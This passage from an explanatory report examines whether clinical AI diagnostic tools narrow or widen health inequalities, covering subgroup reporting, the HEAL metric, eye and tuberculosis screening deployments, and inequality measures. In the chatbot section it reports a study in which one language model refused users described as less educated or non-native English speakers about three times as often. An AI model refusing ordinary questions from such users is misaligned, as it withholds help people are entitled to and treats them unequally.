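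One sensible response is to allow a third verdict besides "pass" and "fail". Bellibatlu and colleagues call a result inconclusive when the confidence interval is too wide to support either, and they reached that verdict with data on 4,096 people from a US national health survey. A purchaser who sees "no significant difference between groups" in a table should ask whether the study was large enough to detect one.

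### Traits that nobody recorded

A maker can report results by income only if someone recorded the patients' incomes, which rarely happens. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the official summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 0.9% gave any information about their social or economic position. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024, and sex in 43.5%. These figures count all summaries that described who took part, whether or not they reported the tool's accuracy for each group.

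A newer approach is to look for groups that nobody has labelled. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested it on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a program to recognise an enlarged heart, then described each X-ray by the program's prediction and by the visual features that a general-purpose image model picked up. A clustering method sorted the X-rays into 15 groups by similarity. Finally, they measured the program's accuracy in each group and checked which recorded traits were unusually common there.

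Sensitivity varied much more across the discovered groups, from 10% to 98%, than across groups the researchers defined by recorded information such as sex, age, race or type of image, where it ranged from 39% to 60%. The program missed nine in ten enlarged hearts in the group with the lowest sensitivity, which included many heavy men. In another group, where many patients needed an interpreter and had medical tubes or devices visible on the X-ray, sensitivity was 37%. A table by sex and age would not have shown the low sensitivity in either group.

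Part of this spread comes from the method itself. It sorts X-rays partly by the program's own predictions, so it will tend to put flagged X-rays in one group and cleared ones in another. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of only 2%, so the program flagged nearly everyone in it, healthy or not. But the groups also differed in how well the program ranked ill patients above healthy ones, which a simple split between flagged and cleared patients would not fully explain.

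Clustering is more useful for finding faults in software than for studying social inequality. The groups differed mostly in how staff had taken the X-ray, for example from the front or the side, and less in ethnicity and sex. Some groups had no explanation in the records. If poverty were the hidden factor, the researchers could not have found out without information on the patients' incomes or neighbourhoods. Still, Bissoto and colleagues note that a hospital can protect a group without understanding it, by sending such X-rays to a specialist instead of relying on the program. Clustering can sort only existing images, so it cannot find people who never had an X-ray.

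### Care without the tool

Performance tables usually compare a tool with the reference diagnosis, but whether the tool improves care depends on what would have happened to the same patients without it. A tool with a sensitivity of 85% would worsen detection in a city hospital where specialists find 90% of cases, but greatly improve it in a district that has no test. A table of the tool's accuracy does not include the gap before the tool arrived (a₀ − b₀ in the earlier notation), so readers cannot use the table to calculate whether the gap has changed.

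Few companies have gathered this evidence before selling their products. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. For another 218 devices, the documents stated that the company had done no such study.

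Abulibdeh and colleagues found even less about results for patients. Of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025, they could link 34 to a registered trial and only three to a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Their search relied heavily on trial numbers in the FDA's own summaries, so it probably missed studies that hospitals ran after a device went on sale. Even several times as many trials would cover only a small fraction of the devices.

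### The clinician who uses the tool

Many diagnostic tools only advise a doctor, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The formula should then use the sensitivity of the doctor and the tool together, which can differ between groups even if the tool's own accuracy does not.

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that demonstrated this with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors and other physicians from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs from a set of 364, most of them showing one of eight diseases, and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw a program's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their first choice. The program was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy on light and dark skin.

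Without help, the doctors were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. With the program's suggestions, the share of correct first choices for the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points among primary-care doctors, with no significant increase among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that a program prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

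A performance table would have shown that this program met the equal-accuracy demand, but the effect on patients would still have depended on which doctor they saw, and people in badly served areas are less likely to see a dermatologist. Small design choices also mattered. Changing the order of three buttons on the screen lowered the accuracy of dermatologists' first choices by 12 points, because fewer of them moved the program's suggestion to the top of their list.

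Each doctor in the experiment had a single photograph and could not question or examine the patient, so the task was more like a consultation by message than a clinic visit. The doctors also learned the right answer after each case, which seldom happens in practice. The result shows that an even-handed program can widen a gap, but not how often this happens with real patients.

Later reviews do not show how common the problem is. Of the 20 Japanese products that Kikuchi and colleagues reviewed, 12 had gone through reader studies, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. The doctors consistently did better with it. In one study, nine radiologists and nine non-specialists looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays. Without the software, the radiologists did slightly better, but with it the two groups performed equally well, which is encouraging for places without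 a radiologist. But none of the 12 products' documents reported results by the patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so they would not have shown a widening gap like the one Groh and colleagues found.

### How often companies publish subgroup results

All of this assumes that a buyer has a table with results by subgroup. For most products on the market, no such table is public. Ruffle and colleagues describe formal checks of whether authorised devices work equally well across groups as rare, and four reviews bear this out:

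| Review | Evidence examined | Subgroup information |
|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies of commercial radiology AI | 77 (14%) gave results and patient numbers by sex, age or ethnicity |
| Windecker and colleagues | FDA documents for 505 devices with a clinical study | 145 (29%) had information on sex subgroups, 117 (23%) on age |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials of FDA-authorised devices | 9 (26%) reported any subgroup analysis |
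| Kikuchi and colleagues | Official information on 20 Japanese radiology tools | None gave results by age, sex or ethnicity |

The reviews cover different documents and use different definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Every review that counted ethnicity separately found that it was reported least often. Only eight of the 545 studies gave both patient numbers and accuracy by race or ethnicity. Three of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis by race or ethnicity, and none reported one by language.

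Repeated calls for better reporting have had little visible effect. Walston and colleagues found no clear evidence that newer studies were more likely to include subgroup results, or that manufacturer funding made a difference. Some of these omissions may have innocent causes. Hospitals do not always hold the necessary patient information, patients can decline to give it, and journals may have little interest in another evaluation of a familiar product. Companies may also have given regulators results that they never published. A hospital can ask the company for these results and treat a refusal as a reason to buy a different product.

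### Google's HEAL framework

Researchers at Google have tried to make the performance table itself more relevant to inequality. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, object that equal accuracy ignores how healthy each group was to begin with. Their framework, short for Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance, asks whether a tool works best for the groups whose health is worst. It has four steps:

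1. Choose the traits linked to health inequities, such as ethnicity or sex, and a measure of the tool's performance.
2. Measure how healthy each group already is with respect to the diseases in question.
3. Measure the tool's performance in each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the tool performs better for groups in worse health.

In *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024) carry out the last step by ranking the groups by health and by the tool's performance, then calculating the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. They reverse its sign to get R. R is 1 if performance is best for the group in the worst health and falls with each healthier group, and −1 if that order is reversed. To allow for chance, they repeatedly resample the test cases at random and recalculate R each time. The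 HEAL metric is the percentage of samples in which R is above zero.

The researchers applied it to a program that suggests likely skin conditions from three photographs and a short medical history. The test set contained 5,420 cases from primary care in the United States and skin cancer clinics in Australia. They measured performance by how often the program's top three suggestions included the diagnosis chosen by a panel of three dermatologists. To measure health, they used years of life lost when comparing ethnic groups, and years of life lost plus years lived with disability when comparing sexes and ages.

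The metric was 80.5% for ethnicity and 92.1% for sex. Because only two sexes were compared, the second figure means that the program did better for the sex in worse health in 92.1% of the samples. For age the metric was 0.0%, because the program did not work best for the age groups with the worst skin health. For skin cancers alone, the age metric rose to 73.8%. People over 70 had the poorest health from other skin conditions, and Schaekermann and Horn identify them as a group for which the program should improve.

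A score of 80.5% does not mean that the program is right 80.5% of the time or that it removes 80.5% of an inequality. The metric uses rankings, so it ignores the size of a difference. With enough test cases, a tool that is half a percentage point better for the less healthy of two groups would score close to 100%. The metric also treats every difference in health alike, although some of the health gap between old and young people comes from ageing and is not an inequity.

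A developer could also raise a model's score on the HEAL metric by levelling down. Schaekermann and Horn compare two models for groups A and B, where group A has worse health. The first model is right for 75% of group A and 70% of group B, and the second is right for 75% of group A and 80% of group B. The first scores higher, although it is worse for group B and no better for group A. They therefore want developers to accept only changes that don't make performance worse for anyone.

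A more basic limit is that HEAL measures only the tool. Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that it cannot show how far a technology will reduce inequalities, because that depends on what happens to patients before and after they use it. In the example at the start, Tool 2 would score near zero in a large test because it is less sensitive in the badly served group. A version of Tool 1 with 96% sensitivity in group B and 95% in group A would score close to 100%. Yet Tool 2 narrows the gap by almost ten points, while the improved Tool 1 would still widen it by more than five.

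### What a table can establish

A performance table does show a limit on how much good a tool can do. If the tool finds half of the cases in group B, at most half of the people in that group who have the disease can benefit from it, however much the health service improves access. A very poor result for one group is therefore enough to reject the tool for that group, or to restrict its use, even without information about access.

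A performance table broken down by patient group can also reveal faults that an average hides. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports differences between patient groups in all three of the medical tasks it examined, many of which did not show in the overall figures. When such differences are published, doctors can be more cautious about results for patients on whom the tool performs poorly, and developers can see which groups to work on next.

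A gap between groups in the table does not prove that the software is faulty. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose patients differ. For example, any model will make more mistakes in a group with more borderline cases. The researchers recommend giving some patients more weight when calculating performance, so that the groups have a similar mix of cases. If the gap then disappears, the mix of patients explains it, and collecting more training data from that group may not help much. The gap still matters to the patients, who may need a second test.

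A performance table is most informative when a new tool replaces an old one in the same clinics, with the same patients and specialists, because reach and follow-up stay the same. If researchers have tested both tools on the same cases, the change in sensitivity shows which groups will gain. To calculate how much the gap will change, the health service also needs its own figures for reach and follow-up, and it must measure reach among all residents who have the disease, not just its patients. With these figures, a service that reached only 35% of residents with the disease in group B could work out before buying Tool 1 that 15 extra points of sensitivity would help fewer than four more people for every hundred of these residents.

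## What deployments have done to access

Performance tables leave out two figures, reach and follow-up, which can be measured only once a tool is in use. Several field studies have now measured at least one of them, mostly for eye screening and tuberculosis. Their results are easy to overstate, because a programme can test many more people without treating more people, or treat more people in every group without narrowing the gap between groups.

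### Eye tests during a diabetes appointment

The clearest gain in testing comes from ACCESS, a US trial of the IDx-DR eye-screening system in young people. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at an academic diabetes centre. The researchers randomly assigned 81 to have their eyes photographed and the images read by the software during a diabetes appointment. The other 83 got a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination matters. All 81 patients in the first group completed the examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second group within six months. The second figure excludes one patient who had joined another eye study by mistake.

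The tool did not increase the number of visits to eye-care providers. In the AI group, 16 of 81 patients saw a provider, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group. Wolf and colleagues compare that 22% with 64%, which is the share of the 25 patients flagged by the software who saw a provider within six months. But the 22% is a share of the whole control group, most of whom had no particular reason to worry about their eyes.

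AI screening did change which patients visited an eye care provider. None of the 18 control patients who went had eye disease. In the AI group, about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had it, judging by a retina specialist's review of the photographs. Wolf and colleagues do not report whether anyone received treatment.

The effect on the gap between groups is also uncertain. When the trial began, 22 of the 58 Black participants had never had a diabetic eye examination, compared with 6 of the 86 white participants. Differences in how long participants had been diabetic seemed to account for much of this. Testing everyone closes any gap in testing, but the nine flagged patients who did not see an eye-care provider afterward were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid. With so few patients, this could easily be chance. All the participants already attended a diabetes clinic, so the trial provides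 no evidence about young people who don't attend one.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) studied the same system in ordinary primary care. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system with more than 30 primary care sites, began installing it at some of them in 2020. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of adults with diabetes who had their yearly eye test, from either the software or an ophthalmologist, rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the clinics that adopted the tool and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the clinics with the tool gained 7.6 percentage points more than the others.

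Whether the gap narrowed depends on which groups one compares. These are the testing rates at the clinics that adopted the tool:

| Groups compared | 2019 | 2021 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian / Black | 61.1% / 45.5% | 60.9% / 57.4% | 15.6 → 3.5 |
| White / Black | 45.7% / 45.5% | 51.0% / 57.4% | 0.2 → −6.4 |
| Least / most deprived areas | 53.7% / 45.3% | 53.7% / 54.9% | 8.4 → −1.2 |
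| Military insurance / Medicaid | 63.1% / 30.2% | 64.9% / 43.8% | 32.9 → 21.1 |
| English / another preferred language | 46.1% / 45.5% | 54.7% / 47.7% | 0.6 → 7.0 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the gap between Asian and Black patients, but these clinics had only 190 Asian patients in 2019. White and Black patients made up about nine-tenths of the total, and their testing rates were already level. By 2021 Black patients had a higher testing rate than White patients, which is not a concern because Black people with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop retinopathy. The figures for patients from deprived areas and patients on Medicaid are better evidence of a narrowing gap, because those groups started with much lower testing rates.

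By contrast, people who preferred a language other than English gained little, but these clinics had only 130 of them in 2021, too few to rule out a gain as large as everyone else's. Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI may explain why some groups gained less, but they did not investigate the cause.

Which clinics adopted the tool also affected who benefited. At those clinics, 39.5% of patients lived in the most deprived quarter of US areas, compared with 19.7% at the others. Even if the tool had helped every patient at these clinics equally, poorer people would have received a disproportionate share of the benefit.

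The researchers did not assign the tool to clinics at random, however, and the clinics that had it were already testing more of their patients in 2019. The pandemic disrupted care between the two years and may have affected the two groups of clinics differently. Nearly all the patients lived in metropolitan areas, and the researchers did not measure how many of the patients the software flagged then saw an ophthalmologist.

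### From a positive result to a specialist

Later research has concentrated on whether patients attend follow-up appointments after screening. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies from the United States, Rwanda, Thailand and China, only two of which were randomised trials. Follow-up attendance was 23.9 percentage points higher with AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval about 13 to 35). Leigh and colleagues consider the evidence low-certainty because the results varied widely and studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished.

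The two largest gains come from ACCESS and another US study with a similar weakness. The second study compared patients the software had referred with earlier patients the clinic had referred simply because they had diabetes. Someone who has just heard that a photograph shows possible damage has a much better reason to follow up on a referral. Staff in the second study also phoned patients to arrange the appointment, which a clinic could do without AI.

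The fairest comparison is RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda of 275 participants, all flagged by the software. Half learned the result immediately, and the rest learned it three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told later. The 12-point difference is due to speed, so a human grader who worked while the patient waited might achieve the same result, but few health services have a grader available to do this.

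In the Rwandan trial, rural patients were more likely to attend than urban patients, and men were more likely to attend than women, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease. These differences are across the whole trial, so they do not establish that a fast result helped rural patients or men more than others.

Nearly half of the people who got their result immediately still did not attend. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, note that few eye-screening studies follow patients as far as treatment or check whether their sight was saved. The evidence that AI improves testing is good, and the evidence that it gets more flagged people to a specialist is fair, but there is very little evidence about its effect on treatment or sight.

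### X-ray vans and tuberculosis

Many people with tuberculosis feel well and have no reason to visit a clinic. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to find them in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Mobile camps offered free health checks to residents over 15. Software scored 9,914 chest X-rays, and staff asked people with a high score or symptoms for a sputum sample.

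Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, 79 of whom had reported no symptoms. A clinic that waited for people to come in with a cough would have missed most of them, at least at that stage. The camps reached fewer men than women, and men made up a third of those X-rayed but half of the confirmed cases. About 1.5% of the men had tuberculosis, compared with 0.7% of the women. Another 406 people came to the camps but were not X-rayed because they were pregnant or could not climb into the van.

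*The impact and cost of using mobile digital X-ray units* (Coetzee, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine units that worked in four South African districts between 2020 and 2022. The units screened 34,110 people and found 1,372 cases. Judging by the monthly averages, about seven in ten of these cases came from containers parked beside hospitals and clinics, and the rest from vans in the community. Most of the people the programme found had therefore already come to a health facility, although staff might have missed their disease without the X-ray.

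Neither South African study had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many of these people would have been diagnosed anyway. Coetzee and colleagues counted diagnoses but did not report how many people started treatment. The same limit applies to the screening total for the larger South African mobile clinic programme.

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that measured treatment among 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. One group received the clinic's usual care, and another was offered an HIV test. A third was offered an HIV test and an X-ray that software read on the spot, followed by a sputum test if the software's score was high. Within eight weeks, 15 of 497 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of 473 under usual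 care. Those who started treatment typically waited 1 day in the X-ray group and 11 days under usual care.

These numbers are small, and part of the difference may come from the HIV testing, since 8 of 492 people in the HIV-only group also started treatment. After eight weeks, the researchers looked for undiagnosed tuberculosis and found two cases in the X-ray group and two under usual care. The trial provides good evidence that people were treated faster, but weaker evidence that fewer went untreated. MacPherson and colleagues recorded how poor each participant was but did not set out to test whether the poorest gained most.

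### Advice for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave an AI tool to clinicians who were already seeing patients. The tool, a language model called AI Consult, checks their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had earlier tried automatic reminders based on fixed rules, but these could not cover the variety of cases. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits that Penda and OpenAI published in 2025, the new tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

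*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later, larger test of patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (who treat patients but are not doctors) at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar, but reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of those who had.

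Failure was so rare that even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect within two weeks. The trial could not have detected an effect on whether people reach care, because every patient in both groups had already got to a clinic and seen someone. The tool might still narrow a gap in quality of care between Penda's patients and those of better-staffed hospitals, but the researchers did not compare the two.

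The studies so far measured different parts of the care pathway:

| Deployment | Comparison | More people tested | More people treated | Smaller gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, US | Randomised | Yes | Not measured | Not established |
| Johns Hopkins, US | Clinics without the tool | Yes | Not measured | Yes for deprived areas and Medicaid, no for language |
| RAIDERS, Rwanda | Randomised, everyone tested | Not applicable | More saw a specialist | Not established |
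| X-ray units, South Africa | None | Probably | Not measured | Not measured |
| Blantyre, Malawi | Randomised | Yes | Probably, and sooner | Not measured |
| Penda, Kenya | Randomised | Not applicable | Better plans, same short-term health | Not measured |

Only the Johns Hopkins researchers tracked a gap between social groups before and after a tool arrived. The others chose places or patients that health services had neglected. More testing there plausibly narrows a national gap, but this is an inference, and it fails if better-served places are getting more tools at the same time.

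### Who gets new tools first

In 2000 the Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, based on studies of child health in Brazil. It holds that better-off people adopt a new health intervention first, so inequality grows. The gap narrows only later, when the better-off have little left to gain and poorer people begin to catch up. Suppose 60% of wealthy patients and 10% of poor patients get a new test in its third year, a gap of 50 percentage points. If those figures rise to 95% and 80% by the fifteenth year, the gap falls to 15 points.

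The hypothesis is less pessimistic than Tudor Hart's inverse care law because it allows for the gap to close eventually. But patients who go blind in the meantime do not get their sight back. Software also changes quickly, so a better tool may reach wealthy hospitals before poor ones have installed the previous one, in which case the gap might never close.

Early US data fit the first half of the hypothesis. Kevin Wu and colleagues examined insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for procedures that use AI, and found that use was much more likely in higher-income areas, in cities, and in areas with an academic medical centre. Claims data miss any AI that a hospital uses without billing for it, and nearly all the claims were for two procedures, so the results describe only a few early products. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, whose authors include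 employees of the maker of IDx-DR, acknowledges that clinics serving rural, low-income and minority communities have been slower to adopt that system. It attributes this to the cost of the equipment, the space it takes up and the extra work for staff.

Hospitals also differ in whether they check their tools. In a 2025 paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to have run these tests. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used such models, with small, rural and independent hospitals still less likely to use them. Most of these models predict things like a patient's risk of getting worse in hospital, so the figures are only a rough guide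 to diagnostic tools. Still, patients at a financially struggling hospital may go without a tool or get one that nobody has checked locally.

This does not contradict the results from Johns Hopkins. An academic health system in a large metropolitan area is the kind of place that adopts early, and within that system the tool went to clinics with poorer patients. The gap could have narrowed among Johns Hopkins patients while widening between them and patients in rural clinics that had no such tool.

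A cheaper product might help rural patients catch up faster. The developers of the handheld version of the eye-screening system calculated that, despite its lower sensitivity, it would find as many cases as the standard version if 7% more people were screened with it. That is a small increase, but the calculation covers only the total number of cases found. If city clinics bought most of the handheld cameras, the total would rise and rural patients would be no better off.

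### Rejected photographs in Thailand

A tool that reaches a poor clinic may still not work well there. The best-known example comes from a 2020 study by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, who watched nurses use the company's eye-screening software at 11 Thai clinics. The software was accurate in laboratory tests, and it was meant to give results in minutes instead of the weeks that patients had waited for a specialist to read their eye photographs.

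The software rejected about a fifth of the images. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so photographs came out too dim or blurred. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and caused queues. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another site, so someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's pay and have to travel a long way. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. The study had no comparison group and was not designed to measure how many people got care, but it explained how a screening tool meant to reduce patients' travel can increase it.

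Later results from Thailand are better. In a national programme that screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, the software found 91.4% of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without it, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. Rejected images are still a problem, however. In three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, the software could not grade 29% to 58% of images. The highest figure came from another Thai study, in which staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils during the first few months.

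Chen and Chen treat ungradable images as an equity issue because cataracts, small pupils and poor imaging conditions may be more common among people who already have trouble getting care. They want programmes to report the rate of ungradable images by age, place and deprivation. Sensitivity figures that exclude these images make a tool look better than it is, especially for these patients.

X-ray programmes have had trouble with their equipment too. In KwaZulu-Natal, Fehr and colleagues began with a cut-off score taken from earlier studies, and the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist considered abnormal. Staff had to collect the missing samples through home visits, and could not reach 22 people. The researchers then lowered the cut-off from 60 to 25. A research team with a radiologist could discover the problem within weeks, but a district clinic relying on the software's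 default setting might never have noticed it.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

Health chatbots seem to avoid most of these obstacles, since anyone with a phone can use one at any hour without a referral. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that people in US areas far from a hospital were sending ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week, and that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours. These figures are a sign of demand, but they do not show whether rural people use the chatbot more or less than city dwellers do, or whether it led them to care. In a 2024 survey by the health research organisation KFF, a quarter of US adults under 30 used chatbots for health advice at least monthly, compared with about one in six adults overall, so use was lower among older people, who have more disease.

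Access to a chatbot also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and had to decide what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they would normally use. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from several.

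The models were from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions. But a tool that depends on a well-phrased description favours people who are used to describing their symptoms to doctors. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT found some direct evidence of this when they gave three language models a description of the user before posing general knowledge and science questions. The models answered less accurately when the user was described as having little schooling or speaking English as a second language, and least accurately when both were true. One model also refused to answer such users about three times as often as when it had no description. These models are also old by now, and the questions were not medical, so the size of any such difference in current health chatbots is unknown. At Johns Hopkins, patients who preferred another language also gained less than those who preferred English,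 although the software there read only photographs.

### Placement, payment and treatment

The projects that improved access mostly put the test where people already were. ACCESS and Johns Hopkins added it to an appointment that patients already had. The South African vans went to districts with a lot of tuberculosis, and the length of their stay greatly affected their results. One van that stayed in the same community for 16 months X-rayed 189 people a month, and 10% of them had tuberculosis. Vans that stayed for a month X-rayed seven times as many people monthly and found the disease in 1.7%.

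Coetzee and colleagues had only one long-stay van to study, so this contrast may be partly due to its location. The planners chose sites partly from records of past cases, but a village whose residents have never been tested has few recorded cases and will look healthy on a map of hotspots.

Payment affects which places get a tool. At Johns Hopkins, completed eye examinations count towards the quality scores that influence what insurers pay, so a health system has a reason to install the tool where testing rates are low. An international fund, the Global Fund, paid for the South African units. The software is a minor expense in such programmes. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) studied door-to-door and village screening of 20,023 people in South Africa and Lesotho. Screening cost about $20 per person, including 80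 cents for the AI reading. The largest cost was staff in South Africa and vehicle hire in Lesotho, where the villages are small and scattered across mountains.

Free software would have cut the cost of this programme by about 4%. Finding one case cost $5,987 in Lesotho and $4,749 in South Africa. A funder that paid a fixed sum per case would encourage programmes to avoid mountainous areas like those in Lesotho, where cases cost more to find.

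The tuberculosis and eye results differ in whether the screening site could treat patients. In Malawi, the clinic that took the X-ray could also test sputum and hand out tablets, and all 12 people whose first sputum test was positive started treatment. Patients with retinopathy usually have to see a specialist somewhere else. Fewer than a third of US health centres that serve people with low incomes offer eye care on site, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, the published plan for a trial of AI screening in such centres. Chen and Chen cite a study in urban China in which AI screening was not necessarily cost-effective compared with human grading, but became more so as more referred patients attended.

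A tool's effect on access also depends on whether it does work that no one present can do or assists a clinician who is already there. No radiologist was available to read X-rays on the spot in the KwaZulu-Natal camps, and few family doctors can grade a photograph of the retina, so software made a test possible that would not otherwise have happened that day. In Kenya, the clinician was present with or without the software. Advice to a clinician may well improve care, but it cannot bring in patients who would not otherwise have come.

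A government that buys software to fill a vacancy in a poor district may feel less pressure to send a doctor. In the Malawi trial, the software looked only for tuberculosis, but a consultant radiologist also read the X-rays remotely, and staff phoned patients whose X-rays showed other problems. A district that relied on the software alone would test for tuberculosis quickly, but its patients, unlike those in the city, would have no doctor to notice other problems.

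## How the effect on inequality can be measured

Most deployments so far have tracked the number of tests and patients but not the gap between social groups. To find out whether a tool has narrowed that gap, evaluators must first choose how to measure it, because reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions from the same figures.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Suppose that after a tool is introduced, the share of people with a disease who get treatment rises from 10% to 30% in the worse-off group and from 20% to 45% in the better-off group.

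| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in treated shares | 10 points | 15 points | Wider |
| Treated share, worse-off ÷ better-off | 0.50 | 0.67 | Narrower |
| Untreated share, worse-off ÷ better-off | 1.13 | 1.27 | Wider |

The worse-off group's treated share tripled while the other group's slightly more than doubled, so the relative gap narrowed. But the better-off group gained 25 percentage points and the worse-off group only 20, so the absolute gap widened by 5 points. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) explain in *Measuring health disparities* that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions when rates rise in both groups or fall in both.

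The last row shows another problem with ratios. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that for all-or-nothing outcomes, relative inequality depends on whether one counts the people who have the outcome or those who don't. The difference in percentage points is the same either way, since 45 minus 30 equals 70 minus 55. It also shows how many more people go untreated in the worse-off group, which here is 15 for every 100 people with the disease in each group. These are good reasons to state the no-worsening and reduction demands in percentage points.

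Absolute gaps also have a weakness, because the average limits how large they can be. If two equally large groups have an average treatment rate of 95%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, but at an average of 50% it can reach 100. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) examines this kind of limit with data on child deaths and maternal and child care from 43 countries. The absolute gap in access to a new test starts at zero, so almost any rollout will widen it in the first year.

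Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. According to *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education*, Johan Mackenbach and colleagues argue that a smaller absolute gap should be enough, because relative gaps are harder to reduce while everyone's health is improving. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that studies reporting only one kind of measure could bias readers' judgments, and notes that methodological reviews usually recommend reporting both. It also helps to name the main measure in advance, because a company that chose it after seeing the figures in the table could truthfully say that its tool had narrowed the gap.

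### Measures that use every group

A comparison of the richest and poorest groups ignores everyone in between. The slope index of inequality and the concentration index use all the groups, but they only work when the groups have a natural order, such as by income or deprivation.

Both start by ranking people from the most deprived (0) to the least deprived (1) and giving each group the rank of its midpoint. With five equal groups, the ranks *r* are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The slope index is the slope β of the straight line that best fits the groups' treated shares *y*:

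*y* = α + β*r*

The slope index of inequality fits a line to the groups' treatment levels to estimate the difference in treatment between the very top and the very bottom of the ranking. For five equal groups, it equals (*y*₅ − *y*₁) + ½(*y*₄ − *y*₂), where *y*₁ is the treatment level in the bottom group and *y*₅ the level in the top group. If the groups differ in size, larger groups get more weight in the fit.

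The concentration index is a relative measure. If *p* is each group's share of the people with the disease and μ is the average treated share, then:

*C* = (2/μ) × Σ*pyr* − 1

The sum runs over all the groups. *C* is zero if treatment is unrelated to rank, positive if the better-off get more of it, and negative if the worse-off do.

In this invented example, a tool raises treatment in every fifth of the population:

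| | Most deprived | Second | Third | Fourth | Least deprived | Top minus bottom | Slope index | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40 points | 50 points | 0.20 |
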